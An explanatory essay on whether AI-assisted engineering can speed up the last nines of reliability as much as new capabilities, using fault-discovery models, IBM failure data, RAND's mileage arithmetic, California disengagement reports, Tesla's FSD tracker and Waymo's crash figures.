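# Can AI-assisted engineering speed up long-tail reliability as much as it speeds up capability?

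## What reliability means and why the last failures take longest to remove

Reliability engineering is the study of how often machines and programs fail in use and how to make them fail less. Reliability is how seldom a system fails at its task over many uses under stated conditions, while a capability is something it can do at least some of the time. A high average score on a benchmark is evidence of capability. A car that drives itself across a city once has also shown a capability, but that one drive is almost no evidence of how reliable the car is.

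Engineers now use AI for much of their own work, such as writing and testing code, running research, generating test cases and diagnosing failures. This AI-assisted engineering has shortened the wait for new capabilities, but it may shorten the wait for reliability less, partly for mathematical reasons.

### Counting in nines

Engineers count reliability in nines, and each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Going from 90% to 99% success adds one nine, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds another. The later nines barely show on a chart of benchmark scores, but for someone who uses the system all day, they reduce failures from one every hour to one every week or two.

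They matter even more when a task has many steps. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer who builds AI systems for businesses, worked through the arithmetic in a guest post for VentureBeat. If each step of a ten-step job succeeds 90% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is about 90%, and at 99.9% per step it is 99%, so a firm that runs ten such jobs a day still sees one fail roughly every ten days. (This assumes that the steps fail independently. Mungel points out that shared causes, such as a login service going down, will often dominate.)

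The later nines are usually hard to reach because of the long tail, meaning the many kinds of failure that are each rare but together make up much of the remaining risk. A driverless car might fail because of a mattress on the motorway, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A system needs exposure to encounter these failures. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could appear, and it can be counted in miles, hours or runs.

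The speed-up factor is a common measure of AI's effect on capability and reliability. It is the time a given improvement takes without AI assistance divided by the time it takes with it, so a team that used to need ten months and now needs two has a factor of five. Reliability keeps pace with capability if the factor for the next nine of reliability equals the factor for the next capability gain. If the factor for the next nine stays close to one while the factor for capability climbs, systems will be able to do many things long before anyone can trust them to do those things unattended.

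### The repair cycle

Removing a failure from a system involves a cycle of five steps: finding it, reproducing it, fixing it, checking for regressions (new failures caused by a change meant as an improvement), and showing that the new failure rate is low enough.

Failures turn up in use or in tests that imitate use. Some appear early in development and others only after a considerable time, according to the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a handbook on reliability and maintainability, and the causes of some are hard to diagnose even then. Reproducing a failure on demand is easy when one bad input causes it, but hard when it requires low sun, a wet road and a cyclist all at once. The fix may be a line of code or, in a machine-learning system, new data and retraining.

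A tool that writes fixes faster also writes bad fixes faster, so checking for regressions is important. In the early 1980s Ed Adams of IBM studied the failure histories of nine of the company's most widely used software products, and he published the results in 1984. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reports that Adams traced every failure report to its origin and found that most of the failures came from attempts to fix other failures. *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) cites the same study for a much milder figure, a net 0.85 faults removed for every one found. At that rate bad fixes would account for at most about 15% of all faults, so the two accounts are consistent only if the faults introduced by fixes cause failures far more often than the original ones. The milder figure is probably safer to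 rely on, because Cobb and Mills were arguing for replacing debugging with proofs of correctness.

The last step is to show statistically that the failure rate is now low enough. This requires a record of use long enough that an unreliable system would probably have failed during it.

Reproducing failures, fixing them and regression testing are engineering work, and AI can plausibly speed up all of it. Finding failures and showing that they have become rare both depend on exposure, which accumulates only as fast as people use the system. Suppose, for illustration, that adding a nine of reliability takes ten months, four of engineering and six of waiting for exposure. AI that makes the engineering ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 months, about 1.6 times faster. The same AI would cut a capability gain that took nine months of engineering and one of waiting from ten months to 1.9,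 more than five times faster.

Whether real systems look like this depends on how much the wait grows with each additional nine of reliability, which a simple model can describe.

### How the tail shrinks

Suppose a system has many types of fault, each occurring at its own average rate of λ times per mile, and engineers permanently remove each type the first time it appears. The chance that a type with rate λ is still undiscovered after T miles is e^(−λT), and while it remains it adds λ to the failure rate. The expected failure rate after T miles is therefore the sum of λe^(−λT) over all types of fault.

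The result depends on how many faults there are at each rate. The simplest guess is an even spread on a log scale: as many fault types that appear once per 1,000 to 10,000 miles as fault types that appear once per 10,000 to 100,000 miles, and so on down. In symbols the density of faults is c/λ, which puts about 2.3c fault types (c times the natural logarithm of ten) in every tenfold band. The two λs cancel:

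∫ λ · (c/λ) · e^(−λT) dλ = c ∫ e^(−λT) dλ = c/T

The failure rate left after exposure T is c/T, where c is a constant, so each additional nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes ten times the total exposure. A team that reaches some failure rate after 1 million miles needs 9 million more to cut it tenfold, then another 90 million to cut it tenfold again.

The same result follows without the integral. After T miles, faults that appear much more often than once per T miles are gone. Nearly all the faults that appear much less often remain, but they are too rare to add much. Most of the remaining failures come from faults that appear about once per T miles. There are about c of these however large T is, and each contributes about 1/T failures per mile.

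The team discovers about 2.3c new fault types between T and 10T miles, and the same number again between 10T and 100T. So under this model each nine requires the same number of repairs, but the driving needed to find the faults grows tenfold each time.

Reliability improves more slowly if rare faults outnumber common ones by more than in the even case. If the density is proportional to λ^(−1.5), for example, the same calculation gives a failure rate proportional to 1/√T. Each additional nine then requires a hundred times as much exposure, and the cumulative number of repairs grows tenfold.

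A system with a finite number of faults can follow the slow 1/√T path for a while, but not forever. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, showed that a program that starts with N faults has an average failure rate of at most N/(eT) after use-time T, where e ≈ 2.718. A single fault with failure rate λ contributes λe^(−λT), which is at most 1/(eT), reached when λ = 1/T. N faults therefore contribute at most N/(eT), whatever the spread of their rates. This limit falls as 1/T, which is faster than 1/√T, but for a system with millions of possible faults it starts very high and may not help for a long time.

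### What IBM's customers ran into

Adams's data are still a good place to check the model, because so many customers ran the same programs. A fault that a single customer would meet once in 5,000 years can only come to light when thousands of machines run the same code. Cobb and Mills reprint the figures with the faults sorted into eight classes by how often a user would meet them. Averaged over the nine products, they look like this:

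| A user meets the fault once in (years of use) | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two classes of faults that cause failures most often contain 1.4% of the faults but cause more than half of the failures, while the two that cause failures least often contain over 60% of the faults and cause about 3% of the failures. Cobb and Mills noted how alike the nine products were and concluded that software should be tested the way customers will use it, so that the faults customers would hit most often surface first. They estimated that this is 21 times as effective at raising the average time between failures as testing every path through the code.

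The table is less encouraging for anyone who wants many nines. Fixing every fault in the six more frequent classes, which hold 38% of the faults, cuts the failure rate to about a thirty-fourth of what it was, an improvement of one and a half nines. The remaining failures are spread across the other 62% of the faults, none of which a typical user will meet in a lifetime. A maker of office software can stop there, but a maker of aircraft controls has to keep removing these rare faults.

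The table also gives a rough test of the two spreads. The faults in each row are rarer than those in the row below by a factor of about 3.2. An even spread on the log scale would put the same share of faults in every row, while a density of λ^(−1.5) would multiply the share by about 1.8 with each step towards rarer faults. In the middle of the table, from 158 years to 500, the share grows by a factor of about 1.8. Among the most frequent faults it grows faster, by a factor of 2.5, though those rows contain few faults. At the rare end, from 1,580 years to 5,000, it grows by a factor of only 1.2, which is close to an even spread.

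Brady, Anderson and Ball saw the same crossover in Adams's data, from λ^(−1.5) among the frequent faults to λ^(−1) among the rarer ones. They wanted to explain why large programs improve so slowly under testing. In a program with one bug, or a handful, the chance that the next test fails shrinks exponentially, as e^(−λt). A large program has many bugs with different rates, and their curves add up to roughly k/t, where k is a constant. The three derived this using an argument from thermodynamics, but it is the same result as c/T. It agrees with an old rule of thumb among safety engineers that a program which must run 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

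Their model also implies that rarely used code contributes about as much to the failure rate as code that runs constantly, because testers exercise it less and leave more bugs in it.

It is less clear how far to trust the even spread beyond the range of the data. The shares in the table look like one side of a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield proposed a bell curve on a log scale in a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, and it gave them a less pessimistic bound than their earlier one. If that is right, the shares start to fall somewhere beyond the 5,000-year faults, and each further nine takes less than ten times the exposure. But nobody has seen faults that rare yet, and some of the flattening at the rare end may be because customers had not found all the faults there. A tenfold increase in exposure per nine seems a fair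 working assumption, though it could be a hundredfold early on and less than tenfold at the very end.

### Showing that the rate is low

The last step in the repair cycle is showing that the failure rate is now acceptable. This requires exposure beyond what was needed to find the faults, even if none remain.

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. If its true failure probability per run is p, the chance of this is (1−p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) for small p. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, pn has to be at least about 3. No failures in n trials therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean runs support a claim of no more than about 3 failures per thousand, which is much weaker than people tend to expect.

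Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in their 2016 paper *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate, to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

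The figure of 275 million miles is optimistic because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all would take 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the 100 cars. For a fleet that is 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles.

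Other groups' estimates are in the same range. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates from Volvo (5 billion miles to validate a 50% improvement) and the driver-assistance company Mobileye (30 billion for a 99.9% improvement). It objects that all of these models, including RAND's, use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula for a record with no deaths. It also matters little for the 11 billion, since a fleet would see roughly a hundred deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to be accurate.

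Less severe events are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and driving 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash is enough to show that driverless cars match those rates. A company can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its cars crash more often than human drivers do. Deaths are too rare to measure with so few miles, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it could be impossible to gauge the safety of these cars accurately until a great many of them are already on the road.

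A bigger fleet shortens the time proportionally. Two thousand cars, about the number Waymo had in service in 2025, would cover 275 million miles at the same round-the-clock pace in under eight months. But the required distance grows in proportion to the standard, so demonstrating a rate ten times lower than the human one takes 2.75 billion clean miles. Under the rule of three, each additional nine therefore takes ten times as many miles, as it does in the fault-discovery model, but for a different reason. Even a team that had written perfect software on the first day would need to drive those miles to demonstrate its reliability.

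### What a software change does to old evidence

All of this assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles add up. Lorenzo Strigini stated this assumption when he defended the RAND calculation against a sceptic in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers in December 2025. A company that is removing failures changes the system with every release, so the assumption does not hold.

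Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million clean miles and its engineers then change how the car handles junctions. Those miles are evidence about the old software. They still count towards the new version, because most of the code is the same, but how much they count depends on an engineering judgement about what the change could have affected. The strictest approach is to restart the count from zero. Cobb and Mills recommended something close to this for ordinary software, which was to measure the average time between failures afresh for each version and track the factor by which each change improved it. A factor below one means the new version fails more often than the old.

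Brady and colleagues give a reason to lean towards the strict end. When a program combines old components that have had years of testing with new ones that have had little, the new ones dominate the overall failure rate. But they also point out that developers can rerun automated tests as often as they like, and so catch new bugs in situations the tests already cover. This gives some protection against regressions, but none in situations that no test covers.

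A change in how people use a system can reduce its reliability as much as a change in the code. A confidence bound from testing applies to the pattern of use in the tests, and real use may differ. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo show how to adjust the bound when the two patterns don't match. Brady and colleagues describe how a debugging team at a software company reaches the point where it finds hardly any bugs, then passes the program to another tester, who finds several important ones quite quickly. Moving a driverless car to a new city or onto the freeway also changes its pattern of use, even if the software stays the same.

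If AI-assisted engineering lets a company release software more often, the software may well improve faster, but the company will know less about the version on the road. A fleet that drives a million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks collects four million miles on each version. By the rule of three, that is just enough to show that the injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers, but nearly seventy times too little to show the same for deaths. If AI lets the company release every week, each version collects only one million miles, a quarter of the evidence. The company can make up for this by carrying evidence over from one version to the next, or by using methods that don't require waiting for failures.

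### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, gave the best-known account of how slow this work is. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why it had taken a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to cars driving passengers around. Karpathy first objected that the job is not nearly finished. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and the drive seemed so perfect to him that he thought the product was close.

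He calls what came after that ride a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and the second, third and fourth follow. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told Patel. He thought his team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla, but he wasn't sure of the number. He expects the same wherever failure has serious consequences, including in production software, where one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

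This is one engineer's recollection, not a measurement. The constant work it describes for each nine also seems to contradict the model, in which each nine takes ten times as much driving as the one before.

Both can be true, because they are about different quantities. If fault rates are evenly spread on a log scale, each nine involves the same number of new fault types, and so about the same number of repairs. That fits Karpathy's description of pockets of behaviour that need patching, in roughly equal batches. Finding each batch takes ten times as much driving as the last, but a larger fleet can supply that driving without adding to the engineers' work, provided that their tools can process the extra data. A team that searched the recordings by hand would need ten times the people. If the fleet grows tenfold and the tools keep up, each nine takes about as long as the last, but with a fleet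 of fixed size, a nine that took one year would be followed by one that took ten.

If a fleet's total mileage doubles every year, it grows tenfold about every 3.3 years, and a new nine arrives roughly that often. Gaining two or three nines in five years would require mileage to grow somewhat faster, roughly tenfold every two years. That is plausible for a company that is putting its software into more and more customers' cars, but it gets harder to sustain once most of the cars that could carry the software already do.

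Patel objected, suggesting that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large models provide from the start. A model that has read about police officers directing traffic doesn't need to see a hundred of them first. Karpathy was not convinced that the models provide so much, since they still have plenty of gaps. If Patel is right, c is smaller, meaning there are fewer types of fault at every rate. Halving c halves the exposure needed to reach any given standard, and a large enough drop could add a nine or more at the same exposure. But each further nine would still take ten times the exposure.

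Karpathy was more receptive to his point that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and agreed that things are vastly easier in software than in anything that touches the physical world. The mathematics of the tail is the same in both cases, but exposure costs less in software. A program that runs on servers may get ten times the exposure by renting more servers or signing up more users, so the tenfold growth that a car company struggles to finance may come in months.

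The model also allows a limited estimate of the effect of faster repairs. If the engineers of the fleet whose mileage doubles every year need six months to remove a fault after they first see it, the cars are always as reliable as they would have been six months earlier with instant repairs. If AI cut the repair time to zero, every future nine would arrive six months sooner, but the gap between one nine and the next would still be 3.3 years. The speed-up factor would be about 1.2 for the first nine after the change and exactly one for every later nine. A team with a long backlog of known failures would gain a good deal more, because slow repairs limit its progress. So would a team whose AI could produce useful exposure in simulation or find faults before any car ran into them.

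## How often human drivers had to take over: California's reports and Tesla's supervised cars

The longest public record of self-driving cars becoming more reliable comes from California. In 2014 the state began requiring companies that test these cars on its roads to report disengagements, when the self-driving system switches off or a human driver takes over. The reports stop in November 2025, so they cover many years when engineers worked largely without AI assistance, but only the start of the period when coding agents became common. A second series covers Tesla, whose customers supervise the car and log its mistakes.

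### What California counted

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report every disengagement in which the technology failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Each annual report covered December to November and listed the miles each car drove each month. For each disengagement, it gave the type of road, the cause in plain language and who initiated it.

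The rule excluded a lot of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include private roads, other states, simulation and any system below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale (roughly, any system that a human must watch all the time). Companies also did not have to report disengagements in cars running under a deployment permit, which they need to run a commercial service.

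The table below shows miles per disengagement for Waymo (Google's sister company), General Motors' Cruise, Amazon's Zoox, and Nuro, which is supplying the technology for an Uber robotaxi. Journalists and analysts calculated most of these figures each year from the state's data. The sources include Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Some figures are rounded, and a dash marks a missing one.

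| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 55 | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 1,250 | 160 | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | – | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 2,022 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | 5,034 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 41,700 | 7,800 | – |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 96,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 17,311 | none in 580,000 miles | 177,602 | – |
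| 2024 | under 19,234 | – | under 60,682 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

### Doubling times

Waymo's miles per disengagement grew 24-fold from 2015 to 2020, doubling every 13 months on average. Much of that growth came in the first year, and from 2016 to 2020 the doubling time was 19 months. Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in 2020, so the true figure for that year could be anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles, and the doubling time since 2016 could be from 15 to 25 months.

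Under the simple model of the long tail, miles per disengagement should grow about as fast as a company's cumulative mileage. This roughly held in 2018. Waymo (2019) reported that its cars went from 4 million cumulative road miles to 10 million that year, and miles per disengagement doubled. But it didn't hold in 2017, when cumulative mileage doubled and miles per disengagement rose by only 9%.

Cruise's series is probably the most consistent of the four, because the company did its California testing in San Francisco. Its figure grew 77-fold from 2017 to 2022, doubling about every ten months. It grew fastest at the start, increasing fourfold in 2018. IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022) found that the performance of each year's best three companies had more than doubled annually since 2015 but grew only 1.5-fold in 2021.

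After that the trends are less consistent. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters in 2021, recovered to about 17,000 in 2022 and have barely moved since. They rose 11% from 2023 to 2025, a rate that would mean a doubling every 13 years, but with 212 disengagements in one year and 174 in the other, the gain could easily be chance. Zoox's very high 2023 figure is based on just four disengagements. Consumer Watchdog reports that Zoox did better in 2025 than in 2024, so its 2024 figure must have been below the 2025 figure of 60,682, which makes it at most about a third of the 2023 figure. Nuro's decline is too large to be bad luck. It had 103 disengagements in 2024 and 244 in 2025, when it drove fewer miles.

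### Why a better figure may not mean a better car

Companies had a lot of freedom to decide what to count. Waymo's test drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, according to Harris, but the company replayed these events in simulation and reported only those where the car would have done something unsafe. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, recommended this kind of replay in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), because safety drivers take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. This approach makes sense, but the published number depends on how good the simulator is and what the company considers unsafe.

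Waymo also estimated how many takeovers prevented the car from hitting something. It put the number at 13 in 2015 and nine in 2016, when its cars drove 50% further. That is one per 33,000 miles in 2015 and one per 71,000 in 2016, a twofold improvement, while the overall takeover rate improved fourfold. The counts are too small to prove much, but minor failures may have been falling faster than dangerous ones.

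Other jumps are hard to believe. Claims Journal reported that Apple's cars went from one mile per disengagement in 2018 to about 118 in 2019. It seems more likely that Apple changed what it counted than that its cars got a hundred times better in a year.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements may also become rarer simply because test drivers come to trust the car. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project before founding the rival company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by their disengagements puts pressure on drivers to avoid situations where they might have to take over.

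How often drivers take over may also depend on where the cars drive. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that its cars met challenging situations up to 46 times more often in San Francisco than in other places where companies test, Claims Journal reported. IDTechEx blamed San Francisco for the collapse in Waymo's figures in 2021, when the company greatly expanded its testing there. Hawkins reports in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* that Waymo instead attributed the collapse to introducing a new vehicle, the electric Jaguar I-Pace. Both explanations could be right, and neither implies that the software got worse.

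The biggest problem with the later years' figures is that they leave out commercial driving. By December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car), about 91 million of them in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Most of these were commercial miles, which the disengagement figures exclude. The 2025 figures covered 3.3 million Waymo test miles. Once Waymo trusts its software enough to sell rides somewhere, that driving is no longer counted, so the remaining miles are weighted towards new vehicles, new places and unfinished software. Waymo's service could therefore have become much more reliable since 2022 even though the disengagement figures have stayed flat.

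### Cruise's perfect year

Cruise had the best figures of any company with substantial mileage. It reported nine disengagements in 2022 and none in 2023, over about 580,000 miles with a safety driver. It also drove more than 2 million test miles in California in 2023 with nobody at the wheel. Cruise concluded that year, after its first million driverless miles, that its cars were safer on average than human drivers.

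On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which did not stop in time and also hit her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, stopping with a wheel on her leg, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. The company halted its operations nationwide (Insurance Journal, 2024) and later shut down.

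The disengagement figures could not have given much warning of this. By the rule of three, 580,000 miles without a disengagement show only that the true rate was probably below one per 190,000 miles. The October crash needed a much rarer combination of events. Another car had to throw someone in front of the Cruise car, and the software then had to pull over, normally a safe manoeuvre, while the person was underneath. If a test driver had been there to stop the car, the annual report would have counted the event as one disengagement, the same as a drift out of lane.

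James Jeffs, the IDTechEx analyst who wrote *Mixed Messages*, was more optimistic about the year. He counted one major injury in nearly 4 million miles of driverless testing by all companies, against one injury per 1.25 million miles for human drivers, and took this as a sign that robotaxis were already causing fewer incidents. But the human figure includes minor injuries. A single event in 4 million miles is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 700,000 miles to one per 150 million, so the testing covered too few miles to show whether robotaxis caused fewer injuries than human drivers.

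### What replaced disengagements

California has now dropped disengagement reporting. The new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights." After more than a decade of reports, the DMV and Waymo, the company with the most test miles, still disagreed about what counted as a disengagement. The DMV's document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one, which is broader than the text of the rule. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) treats California's definition as limited to certain safety-relevant events.

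Companies testing with a safety driver now report hard braking and system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably and make the test driver take over. The DMV's proposed definition of hard braking, from February 2026, covers braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Reporting hard braking leaves less room for judgement because a sensor can measure it, but necessary braking, such as for a child, counts the same as unnecessary braking, such as for a shadow.

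For driverless cars, companies must report immobilizations, when a car gets stuck and needs someone to come and move it or drive it remotely. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) extends this to commercial services, which must also report their mileage and collisions. The first monthly reports were due in August 2026 and the first quarterly ones in September. These reports should eventually be much more informative about the product passengers use, but nobody can combine them with the older data into one continuous series.

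The new rules also require a maker of ordinary-sized cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch a service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Even 50,000 miles without a failure would only rule out a failure rate higher than about one per 17,000 miles, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from the written safety case that companies must also submit.

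### Tesla's volunteers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, which means the driver must supervise it at all times, and California's reporting rule never applied to it. Tesla doesn't publish intervention data. The best substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, where owners log what goes wrong on their drives. A disengagement counts as critical if the driver had to deal with a safety problem, such as an imminent accident or a car about to run a red light.

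In 2024 Tesla moved to end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to go from camera images to driving commands, with far less hand-written code in between. City driving switched over with version 12 and highway driving with version 13. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the tracker's data and listed miles per critical disengagement for the build with the most data in each major version:

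| FSD build | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, as of June 2026 | 1,950 |

The move to end-to-end learning for city driving made no visible difference at first, since versions 11 and 12 are practically tied. The figure then roughly doubled with version 13. With version 14 it rose 2.7-fold based on the main build, or fivefold based on the average for the whole version. The average may overstate the improvement, because it includes a few early drives that went extraordinarily well.

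New versions tend to look best in their first weeks. In January 2025, Elon Musk praised tracker data in which highway miles per critical intervention had jumped from 85 to 724 (Fortune, 2025). The data included only about 8,000 miles of driving on version 13. A month later, with almost twice as many miles, the highway figure had fallen to 624, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*. The figure for city and highway driving combined was 489 miles, 2.7 times that of version 12.5, but Tesla had promised a five- to sixfold gain. By July, the figure for the latest version 13 build was about 340, according to Fortune (2025).

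Version 14.1 had a bigger swing of the same kind. It began at 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement among a small group of early users, and the figure fell sharply when Tesla released version 14.2 widely. Roth tested whether inexperienced new users explained the drop by excluding anyone with under 50 miles, but this changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by no more than half a percentage point. There was also no evidence that the software had become less safe overall. Only 17 testers had usable records on both versions 13 and 14, and on average they did slightly better on 14. Roth concluded that the early figure was based on too little data. That seems right, although 17 testers are too few to rule out many other explanations.

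Roth found one real regression, in version 14.3.2. Tesla had rewritten its compiler, the software that turns the driving network into instructions for the car's computer, and owners again reported cars braking for no reason. Critical disengagements didn't become more common, and performance began to recover in the next build.

The tracker has the same problem with trust as California's data, and the problem is probably worse because its drivers are customers rather than trained testers. They are also volunteers, and the project gives its top contributors weekly recognition. Fred Lambert, who has tested every version of Tesla's driver assistance, wrote in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it's making me dangerously complacent* that he now often travels hundreds of miles without intervening and has caught himself paying less attention. At 2,000 miles between critical interventions, a driver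 might go 30 to 40 hours without needing to do anything. A driver who has stopped watching will miss some mistakes that happen to end harmlessly, which makes the car look more reliable than it is.

### From supervised to unsupervised

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in the summer of 2025. Musk had promised an unsupervised service, but Electrek reported that the cars still needed supervision that October. Customers still had to supervise their own cars in 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of FSD, has set the threshold for removing the driver at about 700,000 miles per critical intervention, roughly how far Americans drive between collisions. Reaching that from 1,950 miles would take another eight and a half doublings.

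Roth estimates that the tracker's figure doubles about every year. On that trend, FSD would reach Elluswamy's bar around the end of 2034. Roth uses a much lower bar, the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. That level is estimated at about 48,000 miles for a mix of city and highway driving, and FSD would reach it around 2031, with a stated 90% range of 2030 to 2033. This range looks too narrow, because the trend line rests on six points and Roth acknowledges that the uncertainty in the projected mileage spans about a factor of a hundred by 2032. At one doubling a year, that is roughly three years either way.

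Crashes are a more direct measure than takeovers, but the crash rate of supervised cars is weak evidence about unsupervised ones. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles on supervised FSD. Roth divides that distance by 1,950, the number of miles per critical disengagement, to get about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash. But drivers were there to prevent crashes in those 2,700 cases, and nobody knows how many of the cases would have ended in a crash without them. For the Austin robotaxis, the relevant record is the crash rate of the cars that drive with no supervisor.

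### The pace before and after AI tools

At first sight, the two series support opposite conclusions about whether AI-assisted engineering speeds up reliability. Waymo's and Cruise's fastest gains came before AI was much help with engineering, and Waymo's test figure has been nearly flat since 2022. Tesla's figure took more than two years to rise from 128 to 209, then rose much faster in 2025 and 2026, just as AI coding tools were getting good.

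But Tesla is at a much earlier stage, when gains tend to come quickly. Its figure rose fivefold in 13 months, from 395 miles for build 13.2.9, released in May 2025, to 1,950 miles in June 2026. Waymo's figure rose fourfold in 2016 and Cruise's did in 2018, both starting from 1,250 miles. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but Tesla's recent pace looks fairly normal for a company at that level. If AI made Tesla's engineers several times faster, the effect is hard to see in the tracker's data.

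AI-assisted engineering could still have sped up reliability improvements. Tesla changed its driving network and merged its city and highway software over the same period, and version 14 probably also benefited from work on the Austin fleet. Any of these could have produced the gain alone or hidden a slowdown elsewhere. Waymo's tools may have helped a great deal with the commercial driving that California's figures leave out. There is also no comparison group, since no company is known to have kept half its engineers off AI tools to measure the difference.

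Even cleaner takeover data would not separate how fast a company finds failures from how fast it fixes them. That would require repair records showing when engineers first saw each failure and when a fix reached the cars. California never asked for those dates, and its new reports begin only in 2026, when AI tools were already strong, so they include no earlier period for comparison.

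## Waymo's driverless record and its freeway construction failures

California's takeover figures left out Waymo's commercial service, where its cars drive most of their miles. Waymo publishes how often those cars crash with nobody at the wheel. Whenever it recalls its software, it must also give federal regulators a dated account of what went wrong and when a fix reached the cars. A few of its failures therefore have the repair records that the takeover reports lack.

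### From one ride to four million miles a week

Google began its self-driving project in 2009. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in one of its prototypes, the first trip on public roads with no driver or staff in the car. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. It took five years to go from a single ride to a service in fairly easy suburbs, and almost four more to open one in a dense city.

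Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million rider-only miles by late 2023 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. That is a 38-fold increase in 32 months, or a doubling about every six months. In an update that June, Waymo (2026) said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week.

In the simple model of the long tail, 38 times the exposure should cut the rate of failures caused by the cars' own faults about 38-fold, adding just over one and a half nines of reliability. Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers has not improved nearly that much, but crashes are a poor measure of the cars' own faults.

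### The human benchmark

Through June 2026, the comparison looked like this:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
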